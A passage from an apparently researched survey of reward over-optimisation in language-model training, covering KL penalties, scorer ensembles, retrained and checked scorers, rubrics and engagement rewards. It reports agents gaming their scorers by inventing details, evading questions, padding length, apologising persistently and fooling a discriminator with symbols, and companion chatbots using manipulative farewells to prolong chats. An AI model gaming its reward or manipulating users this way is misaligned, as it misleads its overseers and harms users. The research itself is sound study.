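A developer can also limit divergence by ending training sooner. Gao and colleagues compared this with the KL penalty by training agents with penalties of various strengths. At any given divergence, agents trained with a penalty got the same gold reward as agents trained without one. A stronger penalty only made the agent settle at a smaller divergence, which stopping early would also have done.

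The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. A possible reason is that π* maximises the penalised objective, so no other policy with the same divergence has a higher average score. The penalty therefore favours whichever changes raise the score most for a given divergence, including those that exploit the scorer's errors.

Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, which limits each update. That limit also slowed the drift from the reference policy, and it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

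In Jaques and colleagues' experiment, stopping early was not enough. They chose the best checkpoint from each run, and the unpenalised agent still wrote garbled questions. Gao's results probably differ because of the training data. Gao's agents kept generating new replies and having them scored, so an overestimate could not last as it could in a fixed set of recordings.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* also varied the penalty. In its main runs, with β = 0.005, gold reward ended between 0 and 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The drop was at most 0.007 with stronger penalties of 0.01 and 0.05, and 0.067 with a weaker penalty of 0.001. The paper concludes that the penalty made gold reward level off instead of declining. This conclusion is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The runs with stronger penalties used one random seed each. The run with the weakest penalty was exploratory,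 and its drop is within the range of the main runs. In the paper's simulations, the measure also showed an average drop of about 0.02 when there was none.

Even if the penalty did prevent a decline, it allowed a lot of exploitation. The agents in the main runs reached a KL divergence of 112 to 261 nats. At β = 0.005, the penalty subtracted 0.56 to 1.3 standard deviations from their reward, which they evidently made up through higher scores.

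### When heavy-tailed errors defeat the penalty

Kwa and colleagues proved that the KL penalty can fail completely if the score has a heavy tail under the reference policy. In that case, policies can raise the average score by any amount while keeping their KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily small.

Their construction gives a little extra probability to replies with enormous scores. Suppose that the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and that the new policy gives such replies a probability of 1/t, leaving the relative frequencies of all other replies unchanged:

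| Threshold t | Old probability of a score above t | New probability | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1.49 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1.50 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a quintillion | 1 in a million | 1.50 | 0.00003 |

The average score rises by about 1.5 points each time, while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 1.1 nats. When the enormous scores are all errors, the agent's average quality barely changes, because nearly all its replies are the same as before. In such a case the penalised objective has no best policy, since Z(x) is infinite for every β.

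Training might not find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think score and divergence would more likely both grow, and they note that a reward with an upper limit rules out the problem.

The real scores examined looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for high-scoring text shows the penalty working well. The highest-scoring text it found was so unnatural that its log probability under the reference chatbot was about −1,340. An agent that produced this text 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from that chatbot, but its average score would rise by only two or three hundredths of a point.

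The penalty is hardly needed when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that expected quality then rises without limit as β approaches zero, provided quality has no upper limit. For example, if quality and error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy has an expected quality of 1/β, so a weaker penalty is always better. The penalty is most useful in cases like Gans's, where the errors are moderate and the worst ones fall on rare, bad replies. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect preference models has worked as well as it has.

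### Harmful changes that cost little divergence

KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of replies change, regardless of what the replies mean. Suppose a reply contains 100 words, and the reference policy replaces each with an equally good synonym half the time. An agent that never uses the synonyms has a divergence of 100 × log 2, or 69 nats, although its replies mean the same as before. Now suppose the reference policy wrongly tells users in 10 per cent of its replies that two drugs are safe together. An agent that makes this claim in every reply has a divergence of only log 10, or 2.3 nats.

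In the two-scorer experiment, for example, training against the Qwen scorer raised the Qwen agent's rate of invented details from 83 to 97 per cent. If one treats these shares as probabilities, the change requires a KL divergence of only about 0.1 nats. At β = 0.005, the penalty for it is 0.0005 standard deviations of reward, whereas the scorer initially rated invented details at least 0.46 standard deviations above admissions of uncertainty. Training against the Llama scorer raised the share of ordinary questions the agent left unanswered from 10 to 67 per cent. This change requires about 0.94 nats, which is still less than 1 per cent of the agent's total divergence.

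The penalty also applies to the KL divergence averaged over all contexts, so a fault that raises the divergence by 5 nats in one context in 100 raises the average by only 0.05 nats.

### Faults of the reference policy

The penalty discourages every reply that is unlikely under the reference policy, including good ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that a reply with zero probability under the reference policy cannot be learned, however high its score. Language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, but the probability of a whole reply can be extremely small.

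Suppose the reference policy repeats a popular misconception 60 per cent of the time and gives the correct answer 1 per cent of the time, and the scorer rightly scores the correct answer one point higher. At β = 0.5, the best policy still gives the misconception eight times as often as the correct answer. At β = 0.1, it gives the correct answer 367 times as often as the misconception. But a lower β also makes it easier for a bad reply that the scorer overrates to become dominant, and the formula does not distinguish the two cases.

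*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that, in unusually long training runs for a reasoning language model, the KL penalty gradually came to dominate the objective and the updates shrank. To fix this, the team replaced the reference policy from time to time with a recent version of the agent, so that the divergence started again from zero.

Repeatedly resetting the reference model weakens the penalty. If training reaches its optimum before each reset, every round multiplies a reply's probability by exp(r/β), so k rounds with the same scorer have the same effect as one round with a penalty of β/k. In Gans's example, four rounds at β = 0.02 would give the same policy as one round at β = 0.005, and average quality would end at 0.555 instead of 0.850. Resets are safer when a program checks the answers, because the reward then has fewer errors to exploit.

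### Chi-squared and other penalties

KL divergence grows with the logarithm of how much more likely a reply has become, so very large increases are fairly cheap. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] − 1, averaged over replies y from π

If an agent always gives a reply that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 999,999. The three heavy-tailed policies above have chi-squared divergences of about 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000, so a chi-squared penalty rises as the exploit becomes more extreme, while the KL penalty falls.

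The chi-squared divergence also limits how far the average of any quantity that varies between replies can move from the reference policy to the new policy. The change is at most √χ² times the quantity's standard deviation under the reference policy. For example, if the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the reference policy's replies and the chi-squared divergence is at most 4, optimisation can raise the average error by at most one point. A limit on KL divergence gives no such guarantee from the standard deviation alone.

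*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses the chi-squared divergence to bound how far a scorer's accuracy carries over to a new policy. It proposes an objective with both chi-squared and KL penalties, and argues that this resists over-optimisation when an agent learns from existing comparisons. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds a chi-squared term to ordinary reinforcement learning and estimates it from the old and new probabilities of each sampled reply.

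However, the chi-squared penalty is even worse at distinguishing harmless changes from harmful ones. In the example with 100 synonyms, the chi-squared divergence is 2¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A limit tight enough to exclude rare exploits in long replies could therefore also exclude a consistent choice of words. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses a family of penalties that includes both divergences, and notes that most practical systems use KL.

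None of these penalties corrects the score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a "last-resort hedge", because the agent still optimises the same flawed reward, but over a smaller set of policies.

### Current training recipes

Developers still use the KL penalty widely, but no longer everywhere. Lambert reports that most training on human preferences in 2026 includes it, while other constraints tend to appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next. The main exceptions are in reasoning, where several teams trained models without the penalty in 2025. They argue that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning, and that there is no reason to prevent this when the reward comes from fixed rules. *Scaling Up RL* replies that this argument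 often holds for models without earlier fine-tuning, but that the penalty still makes training more stable for other models.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large Chinese open model, describes training that kept the KL penalty but varied its strength by subject. It reports that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics.

Some teams have also dropped the KL penalty when training conversational agents. *SpeakRL* (2025) trained an agent to ask clarifying questions, with another language model judging the questions, and removed the penalty so that the agent could adapt more freely. It reports faster convergence and stable training, but its evidence for stability is that the rewards rose and levelled off, which would also happen if the agent had learned to exploit the judge. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) compared training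 with and without the penalty over many turns and found no noticeable difference. But it measured task success, which is harder to exploit than a learned scorer's rating of a reply.

Comparisons like this also depend on how the code computes the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that an estimate of the divergence can be correct on average and still push the agent in the wrong direction, which can make training unstable or make it collapse. If the code adds log(π/π_ref) for each sampled reply to the training loss and differentiates it directly, the resulting gradients average zero and the penalty has no effect. Setting β above zero therefore does not guarantee that the penalty is working. The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected their estimator for a bias of this kind.

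Chat training against a learned scorer can still collapse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight chat model whose developers used another language model as the scorer, comparing the chat model's replies with alternatives. Under their first recipe, the chat model's ratings on held-out prompts peaked early and then collapsed as it exploited the scorer. Under the second, the ratings levelled off early, and under the final one they rose throughout training. The developers also penalised long answers, which the scorer favoured. Unlike the KL penalty, this penalty applies only to a feature they knew the scorer overrated.

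## Repairing, updating or supplementing the scorer

A KL penalty limits how far an agent can move from its reference policy, but it doesn't correct the scorer's errors. Developers can address those errors by, for example, combining several scorers, correcting a known bias, or retraining the scorer on the agent's latest replies. Most of these remedies reduce estimation error but help much less when the scorer has learned the wrong target.

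### Combining several scorers

Scorers that learn from the same comparisons but start from different random values tend to agree on familiar replies and disagree on strange ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used this disagreement as a warning sign. They trained five scorers and tried three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. An invented example with three scorers shows the difference:

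| Reply | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated by one scorer | 3.0, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.30 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| Rated correctly by all | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| Overrated by all | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks the first reply above the second, and the two cautious rules reverse that order. No rule catches the third reply, because the scorers all give it similar scores.

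Coste and colleagues tested these rules with a 1.4-billion-parameter agent, scorers of 44 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some tests they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, combining scorers raised the final gold reward over the average single scorer by about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. Averaging the scorers still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, but the cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but stopping it required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single scorer required a penalty of 0.2, which also lowered the final gold reward considerably.

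Flipping labels at random is a mild imitation of human error because the flips favour no particular kind of reply. Real judges may consistently prefer confident or flattering replies, and all five scorers would then learn the same preference.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human comparisons, including Anthropic's assistant dialogues. They pretrained the language model T5 five times from different random seeds, then trained five scorers from each copy. At the largest model size, the 25 scorers were almost equally accurate on held-out dialogue comparisons, averaging 69.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.6. Yet when choosing the best of 16 replies, two scorers from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time.

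Scorers that shared their pretraining agreed more, including when they were wrong. A likely reason is that pretraining largely determines which features of a text a scorer can detect, and the comparisons then teach it how to weigh them. Scorers built on the same pretrained model therefore tend to misjudge unfamiliar text in the same way. A short calculation shows how much this costs. If each scorer's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the mean of k scorers has variance

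σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With five scorers and σ² = 1, the variance of their average error is 0.2 if the errors are independent and 0.84 if their correlation is 0.8. Adding more scorers cannot reduce the second figure below 0.8. If quality also has a variance of 1 and is independent of the errors, it accounts for 50 per cent of the variance in a single scorer's scores. Averaging five scorers raises this to 83 per cent if their errors are independent, but only to 54 per cent if the correlation is 0.8.

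Eisenstein and colleagues' results on Reddit summaries follow this pattern. Under best-of-n, summaries chosen by a single large scorer beat the original agent's 85.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for five scorers with shared pretraining and 90 per cent for five with different pretraining. On dialogues, both kinds of ensemble beat a single scorer, but the difference between the two ensembles was not significant at 32 samples.

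Scorers with different pretraining still shared some faults. In the human comparisons, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected dialogue replies contained lists. After reinforcement learning against five such scorers, about half of the agent's replies contained lists. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement between scorers is informative near the training data, but that far from it the scorers can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

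*Rent-Seeking Language Models* tried an even more varied pair of scorers, Qwen and Llama, one of which rewarded invented details and the other avoiding questions. It trained the Qwen agent on the lower of the two scores. Independent judge models preferred the final agent to the original 61.4 per cent of the time, compared with 66.6 per cent for training on the Qwen score alone. Replies grew to 728 tokens. Each scorer had also lengthened replies when used alone, so taking the lower score gave little protection against that fault.

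Taking the lowest of several preference models' scores can also mislead, because each model's zero point is arbitrary and the lowest score may come from whichever model happens to have the lowest zero. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

The main drawback of combining scorers is having to run all of them on every reply. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaces three scorers with one network that has three output layers, and reports less over-optimisation than with a single score. But the three outputs share nearly all their computation, so they probably share more errors than separate scorers would.

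### Correcting a known bias

If a scorer overrates long replies, a developer can subtract a length penalty from the score, but the right size is hard to know. Suppose an extra 100 words raises true quality by 0.2 on average and the score by 0.5. The penalty should then be 0.3 per 100 words. Subtracting the full 0.5 would remove all correlation between score and length, including the part that reflects real gains in quality.

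*Rent-Seeking Language Models* shows how a length penalty can go wrong. The team chose the penalty's strength in pilot runs of 150 steps, in which replies stayed within 4 per cent of their original length. Over 600 steps, replies shrank from about 218 tokens to 152, and the agent's win rate was 60.4 per cent, about six points lower than when it was trained without the penalty. The test covered one simple penalty in two runs. The paper also mentions scorers that learn to separate length from quality during training, but the team did not test any.

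Correcting one bias can also have delayed effects. In the forecasting study, the ranking of the altered scorers reversed during training. Developers can also correct only the biases that somebody has noticed.

### Retraining the scorer in dialogue

Another approach is to keep training the scorer on the agent's current replies. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) did this with a discriminator, a scorer that estimates the probability that a person wrote a reply, and used this probability as the agent's reward. Between updates to the agent, the discriminator trained on human replies and the agent's newest ones.

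If people and the agent supply equal numbers of examples, the ideal discriminator's score is

D(x, y) = p(y | x) / [ p(y | x) + π(y | x) ]

where p is the probability that people give the reply and π is the probability that the agent does. If people answer "I don't know" 1 per cent of the time and the agent does so 20 per cent of the time, the score is 0.01/0.21, or about 0.05. An agent that settled on one fixed reply would therefore soon lose its reward for it, unlike an agent trained against a frozen scorer. Once the agent's replies match people's exactly, every reply scores 0.5 and there is nothing further to learn.

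Li and colleagues asked judges to compare the resulting agent with an earlier system that reranked replies by how well they matched the message. Across 200 examples, the judges preferred the new agent's single replies 62 per cent of the time and the older system's 18 per cent. For three-turn conversations, the figures were 72 and 10 per cent. The group's earlier hand-written reward had hardly improved single replies.

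If the agent's replies got worse for a few batches, the discriminator easily distinguished them from human replies and gave nearly all of them low scores. The agent then had no examples of good replies to learn from, and training broke down after a few hours. Li and colleagues fixed this by also training the agent directly on human replies.

Fooling a discriminator is also weak evidence of quality. A separately trained discriminator classified the new agent's replies as human less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for replies sampled at random from an ordinary agent, some of which were incoherent or irrelevant. Even a perfect discriminator would set the wrong target for an assistant, since people often give false or unhelpful answers.

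Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, focused more on the scorer than on the agent. They trained ATT, the classifier that Deriu and colleagues later attacked, in repeated rounds. In each round, they used reinforcement learning to train a fresh copy of a chatbot to fool ATT, then trained ATT to detect replies from that copy and every earlier attacker. ATT also included a relevance scorer to stop attackers from using one reply for every context. After about 30 rounds, ATT's accuracy stayed above 75 per cent.

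The table shows how often three versions scored the human reply above the machine reply. The simpler adversarial version kept training the same attacker and did not revisit old attacks.

| Source of the machine replies | Ordinary training (%) | Simpler adversarial training (%) | ATT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest of the trained attackers | 51.8 | 41.0 | 85.3 |
| DialoGPT, sampled | 45.8 | 48.2 | 69.5 |
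| GPT-3, sampled | 46.0 | 58.9 | 62.6 |
| A turn copied from the context | 97.7 | 81.6 | 96.7 |

The simpler version lost what it had learned from earlier attacks as it was trained on new ones. ATT retained it, but took about 48 hours on one graphics processor. ATT was better than the others at detecting GPT-3, which was not in its training data, but still missed more than a third of the sampled replies. Deriu and colleagues' agent later beat ATT with a jumble of symbols and swear words. This may have been partly because the data was unfamiliar, since ATT was trained on Reddit and gave even human replies very low scores in the conversations the researchers used.

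### Repeated rounds of preference training

A preference model can also learn from the agent's new replies, but it needs new judgements of them. After each round of reinforcement learning, judges compare replies from the latest agent, and developers train a new scorer on those comparisons. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) credits Bai and colleagues at Anthropic with first using this method, to correct scorers that had seen too few very good replies.

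Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of updating the scorer, each of which added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Their agent had 410 million parameters, most of their scorers had 70 million, and they used a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. In the first round, gold reward became negative once the agent's divergence from the reference policy exceeded about 200 nats, but in the fourth it stayed positive at such divergences. Each round gave a higher gold reward than the last for the same divergence, though the gains shrank and, for most versions of the method, were small after the third round. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round.

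These diminishing returns resemble the prediction from the earlier gold-model experiments that the benefit of k successive scorers grows with log k. The second scorer adds 0.69 to this logarithm, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. The comparison is rough because the prediction assumed that the agent continues from where the last round ended, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting it from the reference policy each time.

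Restarting the agent matters because training with a better scorer does not easily undo what the agent learned from a worse one. Agents that carried on from the previous round had become too repetitive to recover, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of old and new parameters worked better, but the worst cases still did not recover.

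The scorers did best when trained on comparisons from all rounds. Scorers trained on only the latest 1,000 instructions still clearly beat the first round's scorer, which had the same amount of data. So judging the agent's current replies helps even without more comparisons. Averaging old and new scorers did not beat using the newest alone, although it helped more when the scorers had 160 million parameters.

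Four rounds took about 35 hours on one graphics processor for each version and random seed. A developer using human judges would also have to pay for new comparisons in each round. If the judges reward the wrong thing, the new comparisons will contain the same mistake.

### Giving the scorer access to the agent's internal states

Retraining the whole scorer after every update of the agent would be too slow. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster method called R2M. As a language model processes a reply, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. R2M passes the lists from the agent's last layer to the scorer, where a small added module combines them with the scorer's own representation of the reply. After each agent update, training adjusts only this module and the scorer's output layer.

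Huang and colleagues give the example of a scorer that had learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The agent exploited this by apologising persistently, and training collapsed. They also found that an agent's internal states differed between exploitative and normal replies. The average similarity of these states was 0.67 among exploitative replies and 0.75 among normal ones, but 0.45 between the two groups. A scorer with access to these states might therefore detect exploits that it would otherwise miss.

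The team trained Llama-3-8B on general instructions and compared its answers with a standard opponent's on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark:

| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with a fixed scorer | 30.2 |
| Updating only the scorer's output layer | 31.8 |
| R2M with random noise instead of internal states | 26.4 |
| R2M | 38.2 |

The internal states evidently contain useful information, since replacing them with noise gave a worse result than using a fixed scorer. The scorer's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose from 72.3 to 78.6 per cent.

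It is less clear that R2M can correct a fault such as overrating apologies, because it uses no new human judgements. From each group of eight replies, it labels the highest-scoring one the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser, then trains the scorer on that pair. If the scorer overrates apologies, an apologetic reply is likely to be the winner, and the update could strengthen the error. The dialogue runs lasted only 100 steps (51,200 replies in batches of 512), so they provide little evidence about longer optimisation. Huang and colleagues also prove a smaller upper bound on error for R2M than for a fixed scorer, but this does not guarantee a smaller error in practice.

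### Occasional checks by a better judge

If an accurate judge is too expensive to score every reply, it can score some of them. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested this with the Qwen agent and the Qwen scorer. With probability p, the team replaced a reply's proxy score with

gold score − F × max(0, proxy score − gold score − τ)

where F sets the size of the fine and τ is an allowance for ordinary errors. The team set τ so that only a tenth of the original agent's replies would exceed it.

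They kept p × F at 1, so that rarer checks carried larger fines. Take a reply with a proxy score of 3, a gold score of 1 and an allowance of 0.5. It is overrated by 1.5 points more than the allowance, so its expected fine is always 1.5, but the reward after a check varies greatly:

| Share of replies checked | F | Example reply's reward if checked | Agent's win rate over the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
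| None | – | – | 66.6 |
| 2% | 50 | −74 | 67.2 |
| 5% | 20 | −29 | 70.8 |
| 20% | 5 | −6.5 | 71.4 |

Across the three levels, the win rate rose by about 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the frequency of checks. The team attribute part of this to noise. When penalties are rare and very large, the few replies that receive them dominate an update, and the agent learns little from the rest.

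Frequent checks also give the agent more gold scores to learn from, whatever the fine. To separate the two effects, the team checked 5 per cent of replies without fining any. The win rate was 68.0 per cent without fines and 70.8 per cent with them, so most of the improvement at that frequency came from the fines. The team did not repeat this test at 20 per cent, where the extra gold scores would matter more.

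The team also tried checking only replies that the Qwen scorer rated much higher than the Llama scorer did. This gave the best win rate of any partial checking, 73.1 per cent, but per check it was no more effective than choosing replies at random. It was also harder to plan for, because the two scorers disagreed more as the agent changed, and the share of replies checked rose from the planned 5 per cent to 8.2 per cent. There was a slight build-up of replies just below the threshold for a check, possibly because the agent had begun to learn the threshold, but the evidence was not statistically conclusive.

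Each run produced about 307,000 replies, so checking 20 per cent meant about 61,000 gold judgements. At the price *AlpacaFarm* reported for crowdworkers, 61,000 human comparisons would cost roughly $18,000. The fine also requires a gold score on the same scale as the proxy, and a comparison between two replies does not provide one. In this experiment the gold models had also labelled the scorer's training data, so the checks could correct only the scorer's errors in estimating the gold score.

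### Written criteria and reasoning judges

A single score hides which qualities of a reply earned it. Developers can instead write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model mark each one as met or not. In the version that *Rubric Dropout* describes, the reward is

r(x, y) = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and s_k is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise.

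A rubric for the earlier question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin might give 5 points for advising against it, 3 for mentioning bleeding and 2 for suggesting a pharmacist. A reply that does only the first two scores 0.8. A reply that does all three and then recommends aspirin as a safe substitute scores 1.0, although aspirin also increases the risk of bleeding. The rubric is incomplete, so it has the wrong target. A judge that gave credit for a warning missing from the reply would instead be making an estimation error. *MetaRubric* (2026) notes a similar distinction in earlier work, between failures of the judge and limitations of the rubric.

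*Rubric Dropout* measures the training judge's failures directly. Every 20 training steps, it has a stronger judge from another model family grade the same replies, then counts the criteria that only the training judge marked as met. The medical run described earlier used such a rubric and still over-optimised.

Real judges have many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one an agent is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add known biases to a judge so that they can see when an agent starts to exploit a particular one, and test whether another agent can detect this from the training logs.

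Rubrics also become outdated. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the concerns in earlier research, along with the possibility that stronger judges may not confirm improvements measured by a model's own grading. *MetaRubric* addresses outdated rubrics by revising and reweighting the criteria in response to the agent's errors, while keeping the original rubric's requirements. This resembles retraining a preference model on new replies, except that people can read the changes.

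A judge can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, working through a calculation or comparing two claims step by step. This should reduce some estimation errors, but the conversational experiments described so far do not isolate the effect of reasoning. They do show that using a language model as judge does not by itself prevent exploitation, since both Gandhi and colleagues' agents and an early version of the Beam chat model learned to exploit such a judge.

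### Checkable answers

For some questions, a program can compare the agent's answer with a known one. Confident wording and tidy formatting don't affect this check, so it works well against invented facts when the true ones are on record. The developer still has to choose the reward carefully. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses w points and an admission of uncertainty earns 0, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above w/(1 + w). With no penalty for errors, the agent should always guess. With w = 3, it should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. A suitable penalty could therefore discourage both faults in the two-scorer experiment, inventing details and refusing to answer easy questions.

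Checkable rewards do not necessarily repair faults that an agent already has. In the public models that *Rent-Seeking Language Models* examined, heavy formatting had already increased before training on checkable answers, and this training left it at the higher level.

In open conversation, a program can check a date or a sum, but not whether a grieving user wanted advice or sympathy. A rubric can mention sympathy, but someone has to decide how much it matters in that conversation, and a judge has to recognise it. If developers combine a factual check with a preference score for everything else, the dialogue agent can still over-optimise against the preference score.

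### Costs and limits compared

| Remedy | Estimation error | Wrong target | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several scorers | Reduces errors they do not share | No help if they learn from the same judgements | Running every scorer on every reply |
| Correction for a known bias | Reduces that bias if the correction is the right size | Can help if the judges share the bias | Finding and measuring the bias |
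| Discriminator retrained on new replies | Reduces errors on the agent's current replies | Rewards sounding human, which is wrong for an assistant | Unstable training |
| New preference comparisons each round | Reduces errors on the agent's current replies | Helps only if the new judges are better | New judgements and repeated training |
| R2M | Improved accuracy in short runs | No new information about what people want | Small extra computation |
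| Occasional checks | Reduces errors the better judge can detect | Helps only if that judge has a better target | Thousands of expensive judgements |
| Written criteria | Moves the error to many smaller judgements | Makes the target visible, but can omit things | Writing and revising criteria |
| Checkable answers | Nearly removes it for the part checked | Covers only what a program can check | Collecting reliable answers |

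The figures for different remedies are hard to compare because the studies used different agents, scorers and measures of quality. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* compared checks, a length penalty and a combination of scorers on the same agent, and only the checks beat ordinary training. That agent had 1.7 billion parameters and answered single prompts, so this result may not hold for a large assistant in long conversations.

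## When the reward is the user's approval

A scorer can predict users' reactions accurately and still be a poor reward for training a chatbot, because people sometimes approve of replies that do them no good. Suppose someone describes a quarrel with their sister and asks who was in the wrong. If 70 per cent of users would give a thumbs-up to "she was", and 40 per cent to a reply that also explains the sister's side, a perfect predictor of thumbs-ups scores the first reply higher, even if it worsens the quarrel.

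Whether training on such a score counts as over-optimisation depends on the goal. If the goal is approval, training goes too far only when users' actual approval stops rising. If the goal is to benefit users, training can go too far even while predicted and actual approval both rise, because the scorer predicts the wrong thing. Detecting this requires a separate measure of benefit, such as the accuracy of users' beliefs, the state of their health or relationships, or their opinion of the advice a month later.

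Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on users' laughter and upvotes in 2019. Companies have since tried similar rewards on products with millions of users.

### Keeping people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company trained scorers on its users' behaviour. Most of them worked for Chai. They tried three kinds of label:

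- Continuation: a reply was good if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages, usually one or two.
- Retry: a reply was bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one.
- Stars: a reply was good if the user's rating, on a scale of one to four, reached a chosen threshold. The app asked for ratings on 5 per cent of replies.

The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on novels. In most tests the app used best-of-4 sampling, a light form of optimisation with a KL divergence of at most 0.64 nats per reply. For the main test of retention, the team gave each version of the chatbot its own group of new users and followed them for 30 days. Retention is the share of users still chatting on day 30, and all gains are relative to the same chatbot without a scorer.

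| What the scorer predicted | Gain in conversation length (%) | Gain in retention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| The user does not ask for another reply | 3.6 | 24.7 |
| Both | 16.8 | 30.3 |

The scorer that lengthened conversations the most improved user retention the least. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference is probably real. So conversation length was a flawed proxy even for a company interested only in engagement.

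The abstract reports conversations up to 70 per cent longer. In the paper's tables, the largest gain from a scorer alone is 51 per cent, with four candidates. Using 16 candidates lengthened conversations by a further 13.6 per cent. Compounded, the two gains would come to about 71 per cent, which may be the source of the 70 per cent figure. The paper still contains placeholders for some numbers, including the margin of error for the 16-candidate result.

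Irvine and colleagues measured only engagement. They assumed that people talk for longer because they enjoy it, and did not ask users whether they were happier, lonelier or short of sleep. They also excluded conversations of more than 100 messages from the average, because a few very long ones would have made it unstable. On one day in October 2022, 1.2 per cent of the app's 531,044 conversations ran to more than 500 messages. Those 6,000 or so conversations would be an obvious place to look for any harm the chatbot was doing.

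A later experiment casts doubt on the link between length and enjoyment. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had 1,161 people chat with a companion bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the bot politely said goodbye too, people sent 0.23 further messages on average. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they sent 3.60. Curiosity helped explain the difference, but enjoyment did not. The team also tried guilt-inducing and possessive farewells, and read 250 conversations that continued after any manipulative farewell. In three quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving.

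Under Chai's continuation label, a hook that draws two more messages counts as a good reply. De Freitas and colleagues audited six companion apps and found manipulative responses to 13.5 per cent of farewells on Chai. The audit does not show that the scorer caused these responses, and four of the other five apps had higher rates, up to 59 per cent. Such responses also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a scorer trained on retention might penalise some hooks that a continuation scorer rewards.

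### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at Meta that comes closer to isolating the problem, because the researchers checked how well their scorer predicted users' behaviour. The scorer estimated the chance that a user would mark a reply with a heart, which happens to about one reply in 1,000. Across ten versions of the company's chatbot, none trained to earn hearts, the average score correlated with the rate of hearts in live use at 0.95.

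The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and varied the weight on hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users (%) | Change in helpfulness score (%) | Replies containing "bye" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | +9.7 | −4 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | +28 | −16 | 2.8 |

Users gave more hearts, so the training worked by the standard of approval. The chatbot also became more cheerful and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. At the higher weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had not finished. At the rates in the table, 100,000 replies would receive 28 more hearts and contain about 2,100 more goodbyes.

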